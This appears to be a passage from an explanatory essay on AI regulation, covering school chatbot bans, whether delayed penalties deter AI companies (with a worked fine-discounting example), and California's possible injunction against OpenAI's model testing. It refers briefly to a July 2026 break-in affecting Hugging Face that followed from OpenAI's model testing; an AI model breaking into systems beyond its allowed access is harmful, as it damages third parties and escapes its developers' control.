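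These rules control only use at school, and students can still open a chatbot at home. The two districts together have under 3% of American public school students, so their bans are unlikely to change what OpenAI or Google trains. They may have more influence on companies that make school software, because those companies need districts to buy it.

### Whether late action still counts

Defenders of late action can point out that companies develop one model after another. A penalty for what OpenAI did in July 2026 cannot undo the break-in, but it may make OpenAI and its rivals test the next model more carefully. Victims may get compensation, and investigators can publish facts that a company would rather keep private. The changes to chatbots for minors suggest that companies respond to lawsuits well before a verdict.

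Others think the important decisions have been made by then. A company chooses what to train, how securely to test it and when to let its own staff use it, and officials usually hear about these choices afterwards. OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's announcement about its research threshold followed the companies' own policies, and no court or legislature had ordered them.

A delayed penalty is also a weaker deterrent. Suppose a company expects a 50% chance of the maximum European fine, 3% of turnover, in three years, and discounts future money by 15% a year. The fine is then equivalent to losing about 1% of turnover today (0.5 × 3% ÷ 1.15³). A company that expects to gain more than that by releasing first may take the risk. An order to withdraw the model would be much harder to treat as a cost of doing business.

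Hugging Face recovered, so courts and legislators have a chance to prevent something worse. But Wiener's objection still applies if the first accident is too large to recover from.

California's suit could let a court intervene earlier in the development of AI models. If the state asks for a preliminary injunction and shows that it is likely to win, a judge could restrict OpenAI's testing within weeks or months, before a trial. The judge would then be deciding how the company may develop a model it has not released and may never sell.
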